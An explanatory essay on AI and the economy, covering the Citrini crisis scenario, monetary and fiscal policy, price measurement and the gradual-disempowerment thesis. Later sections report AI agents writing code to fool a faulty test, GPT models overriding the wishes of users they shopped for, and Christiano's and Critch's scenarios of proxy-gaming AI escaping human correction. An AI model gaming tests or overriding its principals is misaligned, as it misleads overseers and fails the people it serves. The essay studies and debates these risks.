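In February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay that imagines a different crisis. The essay, written with Alap Shah, takes the form of a memo from June 2028 and is presented as "a scenario, not a prediction", according to OODA Loop's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS*. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) partly blamed the essay for that week's fall in share prices.

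*Companies, sectors, countries and regions affected in "THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS"* (2026) describes a scenario in which AI agents do office work so well that firms dismiss large numbers of staff. Those workers had done much of the economy's discretionary spending, so other businesses lose customers and cut costs by buying more AI. Borrowers then begin to default. Zendesk, a customer-service software company, fails to repay a $5 billion private loan because its clients no longer need software for human support staff. Unemployment passes 10% and American shares fall by 38%.

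*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the trading firm Citadel Securities replied that Citrini had ignored economic fundamentals. The first step in Citrini's scenario is mainly a question of speed. American unemployment was still low in late 2026, so the scenario would have to come true within about a year and a half.

The second step, from lost wages to lost spending, doesn't necessarily follow, because whatever firms earn from sales becomes somebody's income. Suppose an insurer replaces staff who cost 100 with AI that costs 20. If competition forces it to cut its prices by the other 80, its customers can spend that money elsewhere. If workers and customers both spend 90% of their income, and the AI company spends all of its 20, total spending rises from 90 to 92. But if the insurer keeps the 80 as profit and its shareholders spend only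 40% of it, spending falls from 90 to 52 unless somebody invests what the shareholders save, as somebody probably would during a boom in data-centre construction.

Citrini's spiral happens only if profits pile up with owners who neither spend nor invest them. The BIS modelled a milder version, in which growth first rises and then drops below its usual 2% a year because displaced workers buy less. Firms in the model foresee the shrinking market and stop automating. That would limit the job losses, but it would also end the investment that had been supporting demand.

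Falling prices would protect people's living standards much better than they would protect lenders. Suppose a household earns 10,000 a month and pays 3,000 on its mortgage, then its income and all prices fall by 40% while the mortgage payment stays the same. Without the mortgage, the household could buy as much as before, but after paying it, the household's remaining income would drop from 7,000 to 3,000, which would buy what 5,000 used to. The economist Irving Fisher described in 1933 how debts become harder to repay when incomes and prices fall.

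Citrini's claim that failing software companies would default on their loans also has some basis in fact. According to the BIS, direct lending funds quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios. If a third of those loans failed and lenders recovered half the money, the funds would lose 2.5% of their portfolios. A loss of that size would have nearly destroyed an investment bank in 2007, but it should not destroy a fund with much less debt. Mortgage defaults would be far more dangerous, because there are many more mortgages than loans of this kind and banks hold many of them.

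Governments could intervene before job losses led to a financial crisis. American unemployment reached nearly 15% in April 2020, yet household income rose and few people defaulted, because Congress sent out money within weeks and lenders let borrowers postpone payments. But that emergency was obvious, and people expected it to end. If office workers lost their jobs gradually over several years, help might come much later, and interest-rate cuts would not restore demand for their skills.

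A crisis could begin whether AI disappoints or succeeds, but the first losses would fall on different people. If AI disappoints, the companies that built it and their lenders lose first, while office workers' skills keep their value. Displaced workers, companies undercut by AI and those companies' lenders lose first if it succeeds. Both sets of losses could also happen together. Competition could make AI so cheap that it replaces many workers but earns too little to repay the money borrowed to build it, much as railways gave the British cheap travel while shareholders lost most of their money. A government would then have to support household spending and rescue lenders at the same time.

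## Can central banks and treasuries steer an economy that AI is changing?

A central bank raises its interest rate to discourage borrowing and spending, and lowers it to encourage them. To choose the right level, it needs to know two things that nobody can observe. One is capacity, the amount the economy can produce without pushing up inflation. The other is the neutral rate, the real interest rate (the rate minus inflation) that neither stimulates nor restrains spending. A well-known formula, the Taylor rule, combines them:

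policy rate = neutral rate + inflation + ½ × (inflation − 2) + ½ × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds capacity, and 2 is the inflation target. If the neutral rate is 1%, inflation is 3% and output is 1% above capacity, the formula gives 5%. Central banks treat such rules as a guide at most.

AI could change capacity and the neutral rate, but it raises demand first. A company building a data centre hires electricians and buys chips now, but the centre may not make customers more productive for years. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) put spending on data centres and related factories at about 0.8% of GDP in the United States and over 1% in Australia in the BIS bulletin *AI and the global economy*. Estimates of AI's future contribution to annual productivity growth vary widely, with a median of about half a percentage point.

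The bulletin mainly warns that AI makes the signals central banks rely on harder to interpret. Strong growth could mean that capacity has risen or only that investment is booming. Unemployment is just as ambiguous. It rose by about 0.75 percentage points between 2023 and 2025 in the countries best prepared for AI and stayed flat in the others. Lower interest rates help if people are out of work because customers are spending too little, but they mostly add to inflation if the unemployed are accountants whose skills firms no longer want.

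Aldasoro and colleagues suggest that central banks should move gradually and follow the data. That is sensible if AI adds half a percentage point to growth. It would work badly in an economy that doubles every few years, because a gradual response could come after conditions had already changed.

### The argument at the Federal Reserve

Kevin Warsh, who became chair of the US Federal Reserve in 2026, had argued that AI could let the economy grow faster without worsening inflation, potentially allowing the Fed to lower interest rates (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*). He did not repeat this argument in *In Our Time* (Warsh, 2026), his August speech at the annual Jackson Hole conference. He called the present "a hinge point in history" and said AI could be a new factor of production, alongside labour and capital. But inflation was 3.7%, and he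 said the Fed's main focus should be on prices.

Warsh left the longer-term questions to a task force. Its three leaders, according to the Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026), are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma and Charles Jones, who developed the weak-link model with Tonetti and is on leave at Anthropic. All three have professional ties to the AI industry. He said the task force's advice would not affect current interest-rate decisions.

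Several of his colleagues have been more openly sceptical of lower rates. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Barr (2026) said in February that he wanted evidence that goods inflation was falling before he would consider further cuts. He described three possible futures: gradual adoption, a "jobless boom" and a stall in AI progress. He thought the evidence so far best fitted gradual adoption. A central bank would need a different policy in each, and he thought the response to a jobless boom should come mainly from the social safety net, education and training.

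Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, made the most detailed case for caution in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* (2026). He compared AI to a "news shock", in which people who expect to be richer later start spending now. Share prices rise, shareholders spend more, and firms invest before AI has raised output. The Fed can restrain demand now and lower rates later if productivity improves, but if it waits for productivity gains that never come, inflation stays high and people stop believing it will fall.

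People who favour lower rates can point to the late 1990s, when Alan Greenspan's Fed recognised a productivity boom and chose not to raise rates despite fast growth. Musalem replies that the Fed did not cut rates because of the boom either, and that the real policy rate was then above 3%. In August 2026 the Fed's rate was between 3.5% and 3.75%, about the same as inflation, so the real rate was roughly zero. In the 1970s, unlike in the late 1990s, Fed officials overestimated how fast the economy could grow, and inflation took hold.

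John Williams, president of the New York Fed, found another difficulty for the productivity argument. In the simulations in his paper *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking* (2026), faster productivity growth holds down inflation for a sustained period only if households and businesses are slow to notice it. If they recognise it at once, they spend more immediately, and inflation falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The second case may be closer to what is happening with AI, since investors noticed it quickly.

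By November the Fed had raised its rate to between 3.75% and 4%. Fed vice chair Philip Jefferson said that AI investment was adding to inflation and that relief from higher productivity would come only "in the future" (Schneider, 2026). Observers expected another quarter-point rise at the Fed's 8–9 December meeting. Warsh said that month that AI could sustain much higher growth and warned of job losses and a fall in share prices, but Rugaber noted that he did not mention inflation. Smartphone prices had just risen at the fastest pace on record.

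The cautious side has the better evidence for now, because the extra demand is visible but little of the extra capacity is. AI also does not fully explain inflation, since more expensive chips alone would not raise prices so widely. In Warsh's own figures, prices were rising by more than 3% for 54% of the goods and services in the Fed's preferred index, compared with 32% in the two decades before the pandemic.

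### Misjudging growth by two points

American productivity has grown by about 3% a year in its fast periods since the Second World War and about 1.5% in its slow ones, according to Williams. St. Louis Fed staff used a statistical model of such periods to estimate a 25% probability that the economy was in a fast one in early 2026. The estimate is of little use for judging more extreme possibilities, because a model built on past fast and slow periods has no category for growth of 10% or 30%.

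An invented example shows the effect of a wrong estimate. Suppose a central bank follows the Taylor rule and believes capacity grows by 2% a year when it actually grows by 4%, or the other way round. The neutral rate is 1% when growth is 2%, and 3% when growth is 4%. Output stays at its true capacity and inflation stays at 2%.

| Years since growth changed | Bank assumes 2%, truth is 4% (right rate: 5%) | Bank assumes 4%, truth is 2% (right rate: 3%) |
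|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 5% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 6% | 2% |
| 4 | 7% | 1% |

A central bank that underestimates growth sets its interest rate too low at first, because it also underestimates the neutral rate. But each year output rises another 2% above the bank's estimate of capacity, so the bank keeps tightening. The two errors cancel out after two years, and after four the rate is 2 percentage points too high, which holds back an economy that has no inflation problem.

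The bank that overestimates growth ends up where the Fed was in the 1970s. After four years its rate is 2 points too low, and inflation would start to rise. The rule then corrects the mistake slowly, because each additional point of inflation raises the policy rate by 1.5 points, only half a point more than inflation itself. Inflation therefore has to rise 4 points, to 6%, to make up the 2-point error.

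Central banks revise their estimates of trend productivity growth, but it takes years because annual growth is volatile, ranging from −2% to 7%. If growth typically lands about 2 percentage points above or below its average, banks need roughly seven years of data to tell whether an apparent rise in the average from 1.5% to 3% is more than chance. Williams showed that official estimates of the trend drifted down through most of the 1970s and plunged only in 1979, many years after the slowdown began.

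A jump to 30% growth would be obvious within months, but economists would take much longer to work out what interest rate suited the changed economy. At that speed, even a good estimate of the growth rate could be off by several percentage points, and the error in estimated capacity could grow by about that much each year.

### Do investors expect very fast growth?

Investors might recognise an acceleration before it appears in the statistics. Someone who earns 40,000 and expects to earn 80,000 next year has little reason to save this year, so lenders must offer a high return to attract savings. Firms that expect high profits also want to borrow more. The standard formula for the saving side, the Ramsey rule, is

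real interest rate = impatience + γ × growth in consumption

where γ measures how quickly additional money loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience at 1% and γ at 1, consumption growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that long-term real interest rates should rise if people expect AI either to make them rich or to kill everyone, because both beliefs lead people to save less. Share prices are harder to interpret, since extinction would make shares worthless while faster growth might raise their value.

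In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Beckworth, 2026), Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, gave an update on the 30-year real rate. At the end of March it was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within its historical range. He concluded that investors were not confidently expecting growth of around 30% in the next couple of decades. He added that a rise to 5% growth would be hard to detect from interest rates, because inflation-fighting and other forces also move them.

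Bond prices are good evidence that investors don't consider a boom nearly certain, but much weaker evidence that they dismiss the possibility. If a boom makes everyone many times richer within thirty years, a bond that pays 100 at the end of that period will hardly matter to its owner. In the Ramsey model, a 20% chance of such a boom therefore lowers the bond's price by about 20%, but spread over thirty years that adds only about 0.75 percentage points to the annual interest rate. A 50% chance adds 2.3 points. If the real rate would otherwise have been 2%, the 2.75% that Halperin saw is compatible with investors giving a boom a one-in-five chance.

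The formula also assumes that the people who set bond prices share in the growth. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs have reason to save more, and Musalem notes that a falling labour share and greater inequality could lower the neutral rate. If the gains from a boom went to a few owners, interest rates might rise much less than the formula implies.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term American bond yields typically fell around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard model, this means that investors lowered their growth forecasts or came to see extreme outcomes, either extinction or extraordinary abundance, as less likely. Investors may still have thought AI was important, because a release can disappoint those who had expected more. There were also few major releases,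 and other news moved bond prices in the same weeks.

Central banks that use bond prices to estimate growth have a further problem, because the investors who set those prices are watching the central bank. Warsh calls this a "hall-of-mirrors problem" and wants the Fed to say less about its future decisions. Saying less should make bond yields somewhat more informative about the economy.

### Should prices fall when productivity rises quickly?

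Halperin also questions the 2% inflation target itself. He and Daniele Caratelli studied the cost of changing prices, such as the wages of shop staff who replace labels or the time an owner spends deciding what to charge. In Beckworth's interview, Halperin explained the argument using the example of a town with 100 firms.

If one of 100 firms doubles its productivity, its price should halve relative to the others. If the central bank keeps the average price level steady, the other 99 firms have to raise their prices by about 0.7%, and all 100 firms bear the cost of changing prices. If the bank lets the average fall, only one firm has to change its price. Average prices drop by about 0.7% while output rises by about the same percentage, so total income measured in money stays the same. Halperin therefore favours something close to a target for nominal income, the money value of everything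 the economy produces. Inflation would then fall when productivity jumps and rise when an accident or a bad harvest reduces output.

The usual theoretical case for inflation targeting instead assumes that each firm can change its price only at random times. Halperin finds this unconvincing because firms change prices more often after large shocks, as they did during the pandemic. He concedes that economists haven't settled which obstacles to price changes matter most.

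At extreme growth rates, an inflation target and a nominal income target would have very different effects. If output grew by 30% a year, a 2% inflation target would require nominal income to grow by about 33%, while a 5% target for nominal income growth would require prices to fall by about 19% a year. Falling prices increase the real burden of debt, as Irving Fisher described, but average money incomes would still rise by 5%, so the average borrower could keep paying, though a borrower who had lost a job to AI could not.

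Steep price falls also work only if real interest rates rise with growth. At a real rate of 31%, the ordinary interest rate would be about 6%. If inequality kept the real rate at 3%, the central bank would need a rate of about −17%, which is impossible while people can hold cash. *time to read less than zero* (2011), a blog post prompted partly by Hanson's forecast of a robot-driven growth surge, warned of the opposite danger, that such growth could encourage overoptimism and an unsustainable credit boom.

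Halperin thinks monetary policy can avoid making the transition worse, but he does not expect it to distribute the gains from AI. He thinks redistribution is a job for taxes and public spending.

### Raising revenue when less income comes from work

Governments in rich countries get about half of their tax revenue from personal income taxes and social security contributions, most of it from work. The American federal government depends on them even more. In the 2024 fiscal year, it got about 49% of its revenue from individual income taxes, 35% from payroll taxes and 11% from corporate income taxes.

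Suppose a country taxes income from work at 30% and income from capital at 15%. If labour's share of income falls, tax revenue falls too, unless total income grows enough to offset this.

| Labour share | Revenue per 100 of income | Growth in income needed to keep revenue steady |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24 | none |
| 42% | 21.3 | 13% |
| 20% | 18 | 33% |
| 0% | 15 | 60% |

Growth of 30% a year would make up even the largest revenue loss within two years. At 2% growth, it would take more than fourteen years to replace the revenue lost when the labour share falls to 20%, while the government supported more people without work. The greatest risk to treasuries is therefore AI that replaces workers without making the economy grow much faster.

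Even if fast growth eventually comes, governments could be hurt if the expectation of growth raises interest rates before growth raises revenue. For each percentage point that rates rise, a government whose debt equals a year's output would pay an additional 1% of output in interest each year, once it has refinanced all its debt.

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2025), Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood examined what governments could tax instead. They suggest that consumption taxes could become the main source of revenue if AI displaces workers but people still consume most of what the economy produces. A sales tax collects from capital owners when they spend their profits, but it collects little when they reinvest them, and in Binder's fast-growing economies about half of output goes into more machines.

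Korinek and Lockwood therefore consider a later stage in which autonomous AI systems produce most output and use a growing share of it. Taxing those systems is like harvesting a forest, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In the invented robot economy with 15% growth, robots worth 100 produced 50 a year, and their owners reinvested 40% of that. If the government took 10 of the 50 and owners reinvested 40% of the rest, growth would fall to 11%, and the economy would double in between six and seven years instead of five. How much the government should take depends on how people weigh income now against income later.

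Governments could also tax computing, through the chips in data centres or the tokens (small units of text) that AI companies charge for. Warsh cites reports that the two leading laboratories sell more than $100 billion of tokens a year. A 10% tax would raise about $10 billion if sales held up, while American payroll taxes raised about $1.7 trillion in 2024. Token sales had grown roughly sixfold in a year, so the gap could soon narrow. But a token tax would make AI more expensive for firms that use it to help their workers, and a laboratory could respond by charging per task instead.

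Taxing profits is difficult because companies can move them. An AI company might run its data centre in one country, sell subscriptions in a second and assign the rights to its software to a subsidiary in a third, where tax rates are low. The subsidiary then charges the rest of the company for using the software, so most of the profit is recorded there. *The Missing Profits of Nations* estimates that multinational companies moved 36% of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinationals, but a 2026 agreement largely exempts groups with American parent companies, which include most of the biggest AI firms.

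Customers are much harder to move than profits. A country can tax an AI subscription where the buyer lives, regardless of where the seller holds its software rights. Land, power stations and finished data centres are also hard to move, though a data centre's owner can build the next one in another country.

### What price indexes and GDP would miss

Both institutions also depend on statistics that work best when products change slowly. A price index compares the cost of the same goods at different times, so new goods are hard to include. Mobile phones went on sale in the United States in 1983, but the consumer price index did not include them until 1998. The economist Jerry Hausman estimated that this omission overstated annual inflation in telephone services by 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points.

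Suppose lawyers write 1,000 contracts a year at 200 each. AI then writes equally good ones for 2, and people order 5,000 a year. Spending on contracts falls from 200,000 to 10,000, although people have five times as many. If statisticians treat an AI contract as a new product, they miss the 99% price cut, and the economy appears to have shrunk. If they treat it as the same product, the result depends on which prices they use. The additional contracts are worth 800,000 at the old prices but only 8,000 at the new ones. Statistical agencies usually average the two comparisons. This is reasonable when prices change by a few per cent, but the result is nearly arbitrary when they change a hundredfold.

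These errors affect policy directly. If an index overstates inflation by 2 percentage points a year, a central bank that meets its 2% target is really keeping prices flat, and official real growth figures are 2 points too low. A pension linked to the index would gain about 22% in real value over ten years without the legislature deciding to increase it.

Real GDP can also understate how much a country has gained from trade, because it measures the volume of production and leaves out gains from higher export prices. AI has pushed up the price of exported chips, and Aldasoro and colleagues found that national income and purchasing power in exporters such as Korea and Malaysia have therefore risen substantially more than real GDP.

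A central bank that targets nominal income avoids part of the problem, because statisticians don't have to divide a change in spending into prices and quantities. But they would still miss whatever people get for free, and the central bank would still need to know how its interest rate affects spending.

### Which tools would still work?

Interest rates would have much less effect on investment in automation if returns became very high. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks. Raising the interest rate from 4% to 10% would add about $200 to the cost of borrowing for it, too little to deter a buyer. The same increase would add $18,000 a year to the interest on a $300,000 variable-rate mortgage. If a central bank tried to slow a robot boom by raising rates, home purchases would stop long before robot purchases did.

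Limits on quantities do not have this weakness. China's government slowed its economy in the 1990s by restricting credit and investment directly, and a government could similarly limit bank lending to data centres or their connections to the power grid. Such limits need officials who can decide which projects to refuse, and companies with their own cash can ignore limits on lending.

The automatic support that Friedman favoured relies on payroll taxes and unemployment insurance, and both would weaken as fewer people had jobs. Unemployment benefits are usually temporary, which suits workers who will soon find another job but not those whose occupation has disappeared.

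Sales taxes, land taxes and direct payments to households would keep working, because none of them requires the taxpayer or recipient to have a job. Central banks could still lend to solvent banks in a panic, as long as people owe their debts in the national currency. If AI agents traded mostly in their own currency, as Tomašev and colleagues propose, the central bank would have much less influence over that part of the economy.

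## Would an economy run mostly by machines still serve people?

A central bank could meet its inflation target every year while the economy produced less and less of what people wanted. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that this could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked. In their account, people gradually lose influence as machines replace them in the economy, government and culture, without any AI seizing power.

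People now do most of the work and buy most of the output, so firms have good reason to produce what people want. The economic argument is that if competition pushes firms to give both work and decisions to AI, people will receive a smaller share of income and so have less influence over what firms produce.

### Why the economy serves people now

Household spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to workers as pay. In an example from Kulveit and colleagues, farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee mostly to earn money, and customers can buy it because they have earned money too. Carvalho (2025) notes in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that American workers' share of GDP has fallen to its lowest level since the Great Depression, although Kulveit and colleagues describe it as stable for over a century.

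People sometimes steer the economy deliberately, through strikes, boycotts or their choice of employer. Kulveit and colleagues think people have far more influence without trying, because firms need them as customers and workers. This influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

For the same reason, nobody can test the claim directly, and history supports only a weak version of it. British mill owners needed workers throughout Engels' pause, yet living standards stalled. Slaves have also been bought and sold in markets. Being needed has never guaranteed people good treatment, but it has given them labour to withhold, as the Honda strikers in Foshan did in 2010. Workers whom nobody needed would probably do worse in most cases.

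### Why firms would hand over decisions

A company that waits for a manager to approve each purchase may lose business to one that doesn't. A firm can also copy an AI accountant for the cost of the computing, while a human accountant needs years of training. Employers who hire people must pay payroll taxes and follow wage and safety laws, few of which apply when they use AI. People who expect AI to take over an occupation have less reason to train for it, which later leaves firms with fewer skilled people to hire and more reason to automate.

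Some of this is already visible. In Microsoft's simulated market, restaurants gained far more from answering quickly than from making a better offer. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations, concentrated where AI replaced work rather than assisting with it. This is consistent with firms removing the junior jobs in which people become experts, but it doesn't show that fewer people will become experts.

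However, regulation can resist competitive pressure for a long time. Autopilots fly airliners for most of each journey, but regulators still require two pilots. There is good evidence of pressure to delegate, but the claim that it will eventually reach nearly every important decision is a forecast.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could come to govern society without anyone ever deciding that it should. Firms and officials would delegate one task at a time, and each task would look about as harmless as letting AI drive a car.

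### Richer with less influence, or simply poorer

Suppose people spend 90 a year and automated firms spend 10 buying machines and materials from each other. People's spending grows by 5% a year and the automated firms' by 30%.

| Year | People's spending | Automated firms' spending | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 10 | 147 | 138 | 52% |
| 20 | 239 | 1,900 | 11% |

After twenty years, people are 2.7 times as rich, but about nine tenths of production is for someone or something else. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Restrepo's model of full automation has a similar outcome. As Catalini and colleagues summarise it, the labour share falls towards zero, but total wages never drop below their pre-AI level.

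Kulveit and colleagues consider this outcome an enormous loss, even with people 2.7 times as rich, because humanity could no longer direct most resources towards ends it had chosen. Many people would gladly accept that much wealth, and reasonable people can reject the value judgement behind calling the outcome a loss. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in a profile also called *Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that some versions of disempowerment could look like a utopia, and says it is very uncertain about how likely the various scenarios are.

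Absolute disempowerment would be much worse. People would struggle to afford necessities in an economy that looked rich, because automated firms would outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. In the example, total spending grows 21-fold in twenty years. If landowners receive a fixed share of it, the rent on a hectare also rises 21-fold, and people with 2.7 times their old income can rent only an eighth as much land as before. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz similarly warned in 2018 that AI could compete with people for resources until basic goods became unaffordable.

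This version is the most speculative part of the argument because it depends on several further assumptions. The first is that people would not own the land, since owners would collect the rent. The second is that machines would need the same land as people, although solar panels and data centres can stand in a desert. The third is that governments would not reserve any land for farming.

Kulveit and colleagues include a simulated path, inspired by work by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise for years as machines take over more tasks, then collapse shortly before the last tasks are automated. This may be realistic, but it also means that rising wages could be only weak evidence against the thesis until late in the process.

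### Earlier versions of the argument

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers support families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys the car to drive her child to football. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, each time for good commercial reasons. Later an automated fund owns the company, and its batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. The economy keeps growing, but production is no longer connected to what anybody wants.

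Alexander then countered his own argument. A mining-robot company and a steel company could in principle supply each other forever, but he saw no reason for anyone to finance such a loop. The first companies must sell to people, and later companies sell to earlier ones, so every chain should end with a human customer and a human shareholder. He thought people would drop out of these chains only by accident, for instance if a hundred layers of companies each served the next slightly badly.

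Companies without owners probably would not come to hold a large share of the robots by accident, but they could by growing faster than other companies. In the invented robot economy, owners who reinvested 40% of output increased their stock of robots by 15% a year. A company with no owners to pay could reinvest everything and grow by 45% a year. If such companies started with 1% of all robots and earned the same return as the others, they would have half of all robots within twenty years.

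Governments can forbid this, and Britain has restricted something similar. Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, left most of his fortune to accumulate until every son, grandson and great-grandson alive at his death had died. People calculated that the fortune might become enormous, and in 1800 Parliament restricted such trusts. Thellusson's trust survived, but lawsuits and poor management consumed most of the growth.

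Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, worried more about what companies would aim for. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he argued that AI will be best at goals that people can measure quickly, because it can try many strategies and keep those that score well. Reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime, and police software that minimises complaints might learn to discourage people from complaining. At first, people would correct such measures. Eventually they would need AI to make the corrections, and that AI would also pursue some measurable goal. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong.

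There is good evidence that people and AI systems can meet a target without serving its purpose. Staff at the American bank Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for, to meet managers' sales targets. The AI agents in Vaid's experiments wrote code to fool a faulty test. But investigators uncovered the Wells Fargo accounts and regulators fined the bank, so the claim that faulty measures would lead to a permanent loss of control remains conjecture. Christiano was also describing what happens if developers fail to make AI do what its users intend, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if developers succeed.

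In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch focuses on processes rather than particular systems. He compares such a process to a group walking to a restaurant, which still gets there even if people change places or briefly wander off. AI replaces managers first in one of his stories and engineers first in another. In a third, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the automated companies, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind.

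All three stories end with a "production web" of automated firms in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing that trade mainly with each other. These firms eventually use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. Critch concludes that making one company or AI system safe would not be enough to prevent this. His variations show that the outcome needn't depend on who automates first, but he chose the ending each time, so the stories are little evidence of how likely it is.

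### How a supply chain could escape correction

Suppose a supermarket buys bread from a bakery, which buys flour from a mill, which buys wheat from a farm. The farm needs fertiliser, and the fertiliser plant runs on electricity.

The supermarket lets AI choose its suppliers, which lowers its costs by 3%. Since that is more than many supermarkets earn in profit, its competitors have to follow. The AI favours suppliers that answer at once, so the bakery and the mill let their own AI agents negotiate. The farm's bank offers cheaper loans to farms that AI manages, because they fail less often. The power company's AI sells electricity to the highest bidder. A robot factory offers 60 a unit, while the fertiliser plant can afford only 50, so the robot factory gets the electricity. Fertiliser runs short, and bread becomes more expensive.

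Each firm made a sensible decision, and none can easily reverse the result. The supermarket sees a higher price without knowing the cause. The power company's directors could favour the fertiliser plant, but they would give up a sixth of the revenue on every unit and have to explain that to shareholders. A regulator finds no illegal contract. Critch points out that competition law is based on harm to consumers, which is hard to show when automated firms have made most goods cheaper. If the government rations electricity, the robot factory may move abroad. After ten years, perhaps nobody at the power company remembers how to run the network without AI.

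The one remaining correction is the price mechanism Hayek described. If people are willing to pay more for bread, the fertiliser plant can afford to offer 61 for electricity and get its supply back. This works just as well if software does all the trading, so delegation alone does not cut people off from production. People lose control of this chain if they can no longer outbid the robot factory, or if the AI systems stop doing what their owners want.

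Much therefore depends on who gets the robot factory's profits. If it pays dividends to the people who buy bread, they can use that money to outbid the factory.

### Horses and oil states

In 1983 Wassily Leontief, the inventor of input-output tables, compared workers to farm horses, which tractors had first made less important and then replaced. Earlier machines had created work for horses, much as cheap yarn did for hand weavers. Railways, for example, needed horses to carry goods to and from stations. The number of horses and mules in the United States had passed 21 million by 1900, but it fell to about 3 million by 1960.

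Horses could not simply have worked for less, as Gregory Clark explained in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). There was always a wage at which every horse would have been employed, but it no longer covered the cost of feed. The comparison shows that a long history of new jobs does not guarantee workers another one at a living wage.

The comparison with horses is misleading in other ways. Unlike horses, people buy goods, can own property, and can vote for laws that restrict the machines replacing them. People who lose their jobs could live on income from capital or on government payments. But the poorer half of American households own only about 2.5% of the country's private wealth, so for them the main difference from horses is the vote.

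*Gradual Disempowerment* closely examines states that did not need their citizens' work. Governments funded mainly by oil revenue do not have to tax people much, so they have less reason to listen to them. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies might behave the same way.

The oil states differ a great deal. Equatorial Guinea became one of Africa's richest countries per person after it found oil in the 1990s, yet about three quarters of its people lived below the national poverty line in 2006. In Qatar, where foreigners do most of the work, citizens live very well but have little say in government. Norway was already a democracy with capable institutions when it found oil, and it remained one.

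Researchers disagree about how much oil itself affects democracy. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that states dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no sign that growing oil income made them more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the effect appeared from about 1980, after governments had taken over oil production from foreign companies. On this evidence, government income that does not depend on citizens probably helps existing autocrats more than it undermines established democracies.

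The comparison with oil states may be too reassuring, because even the richest oil state needs human soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could replace these people too.

### Do cleverer agents serve people worse?

Robin Hanson replied to Christiano in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) by pointing to economists' long study of people who hire a better-informed agent, such as a lawyer or a fund manager. Economists have found that it is harder to get good service when agents can hide what they do, when results are noisy and when agents can easily coordinate with each other. They have not found that cleverer agents serve people worse. Their models typically assume perfectly rational agents, who still take only limited advantage of the people who hire them.

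Suppose a manager earns 100 for a client and keeps 10, leaving the client 90. If a far more capable manager earns 1,000, the client is worse off only if that manager keeps more than 910. Hanson asks why anyone should expect the manager's take to jump that much. He doubts that a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king, would be better off with less capable advisers.

Edward V became king of England in 1483, aged twelve. His protector was his uncle Richard, an experienced commander and administrator, who took the throne within three months. Most child rulers fared better, but Edward's case illustrates a problem that Hanson's argument leaves out. Models of hired agents usually assume that somebody else enforces the contract, and that assumption could fail if AI also worked for the courts, the police and the auditors.

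AI might also worsen the conditions that Hanson lists. People cannot follow thousands of decisions a second, and copies of one model may coordinate easily. But copies are also easy to replace, which should weaken their bargaining position. In response to Hanson, one reader cited an experiment by Phelps and Ranson (2023), in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes overrode the wishes of the person they were shopping for. Both models are old and the task was simple, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether the losses would outgrow the benefits.

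Hanson's objection is a strong argument against the claim that better AI would leave its clients much worse off, but it does not address the loss of income central to *Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that AI systems that must be paid could save and eventually control most capital, but treats that as a separate, well-known concern.

### Could people keep control by owning the machines?

If people own the automated firms, they receive the profits however little they work. They could spend the money on goods such as bread, and they could vote as shareholders to replace a board that ignored them.

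*Gradual Disempowerment* cites a counterargument by Beren Millidge, who compares humanity to the English landed aristocracy. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, landowners had most of the capital and controlled Parliament, but entrepreneurs overtook them. This is consistent with Crafts's figures, in which landowners' share of British income fell by more than half between 1770 and 1860. The growth was in factories and railways, while many landowners kept their money in farmland.

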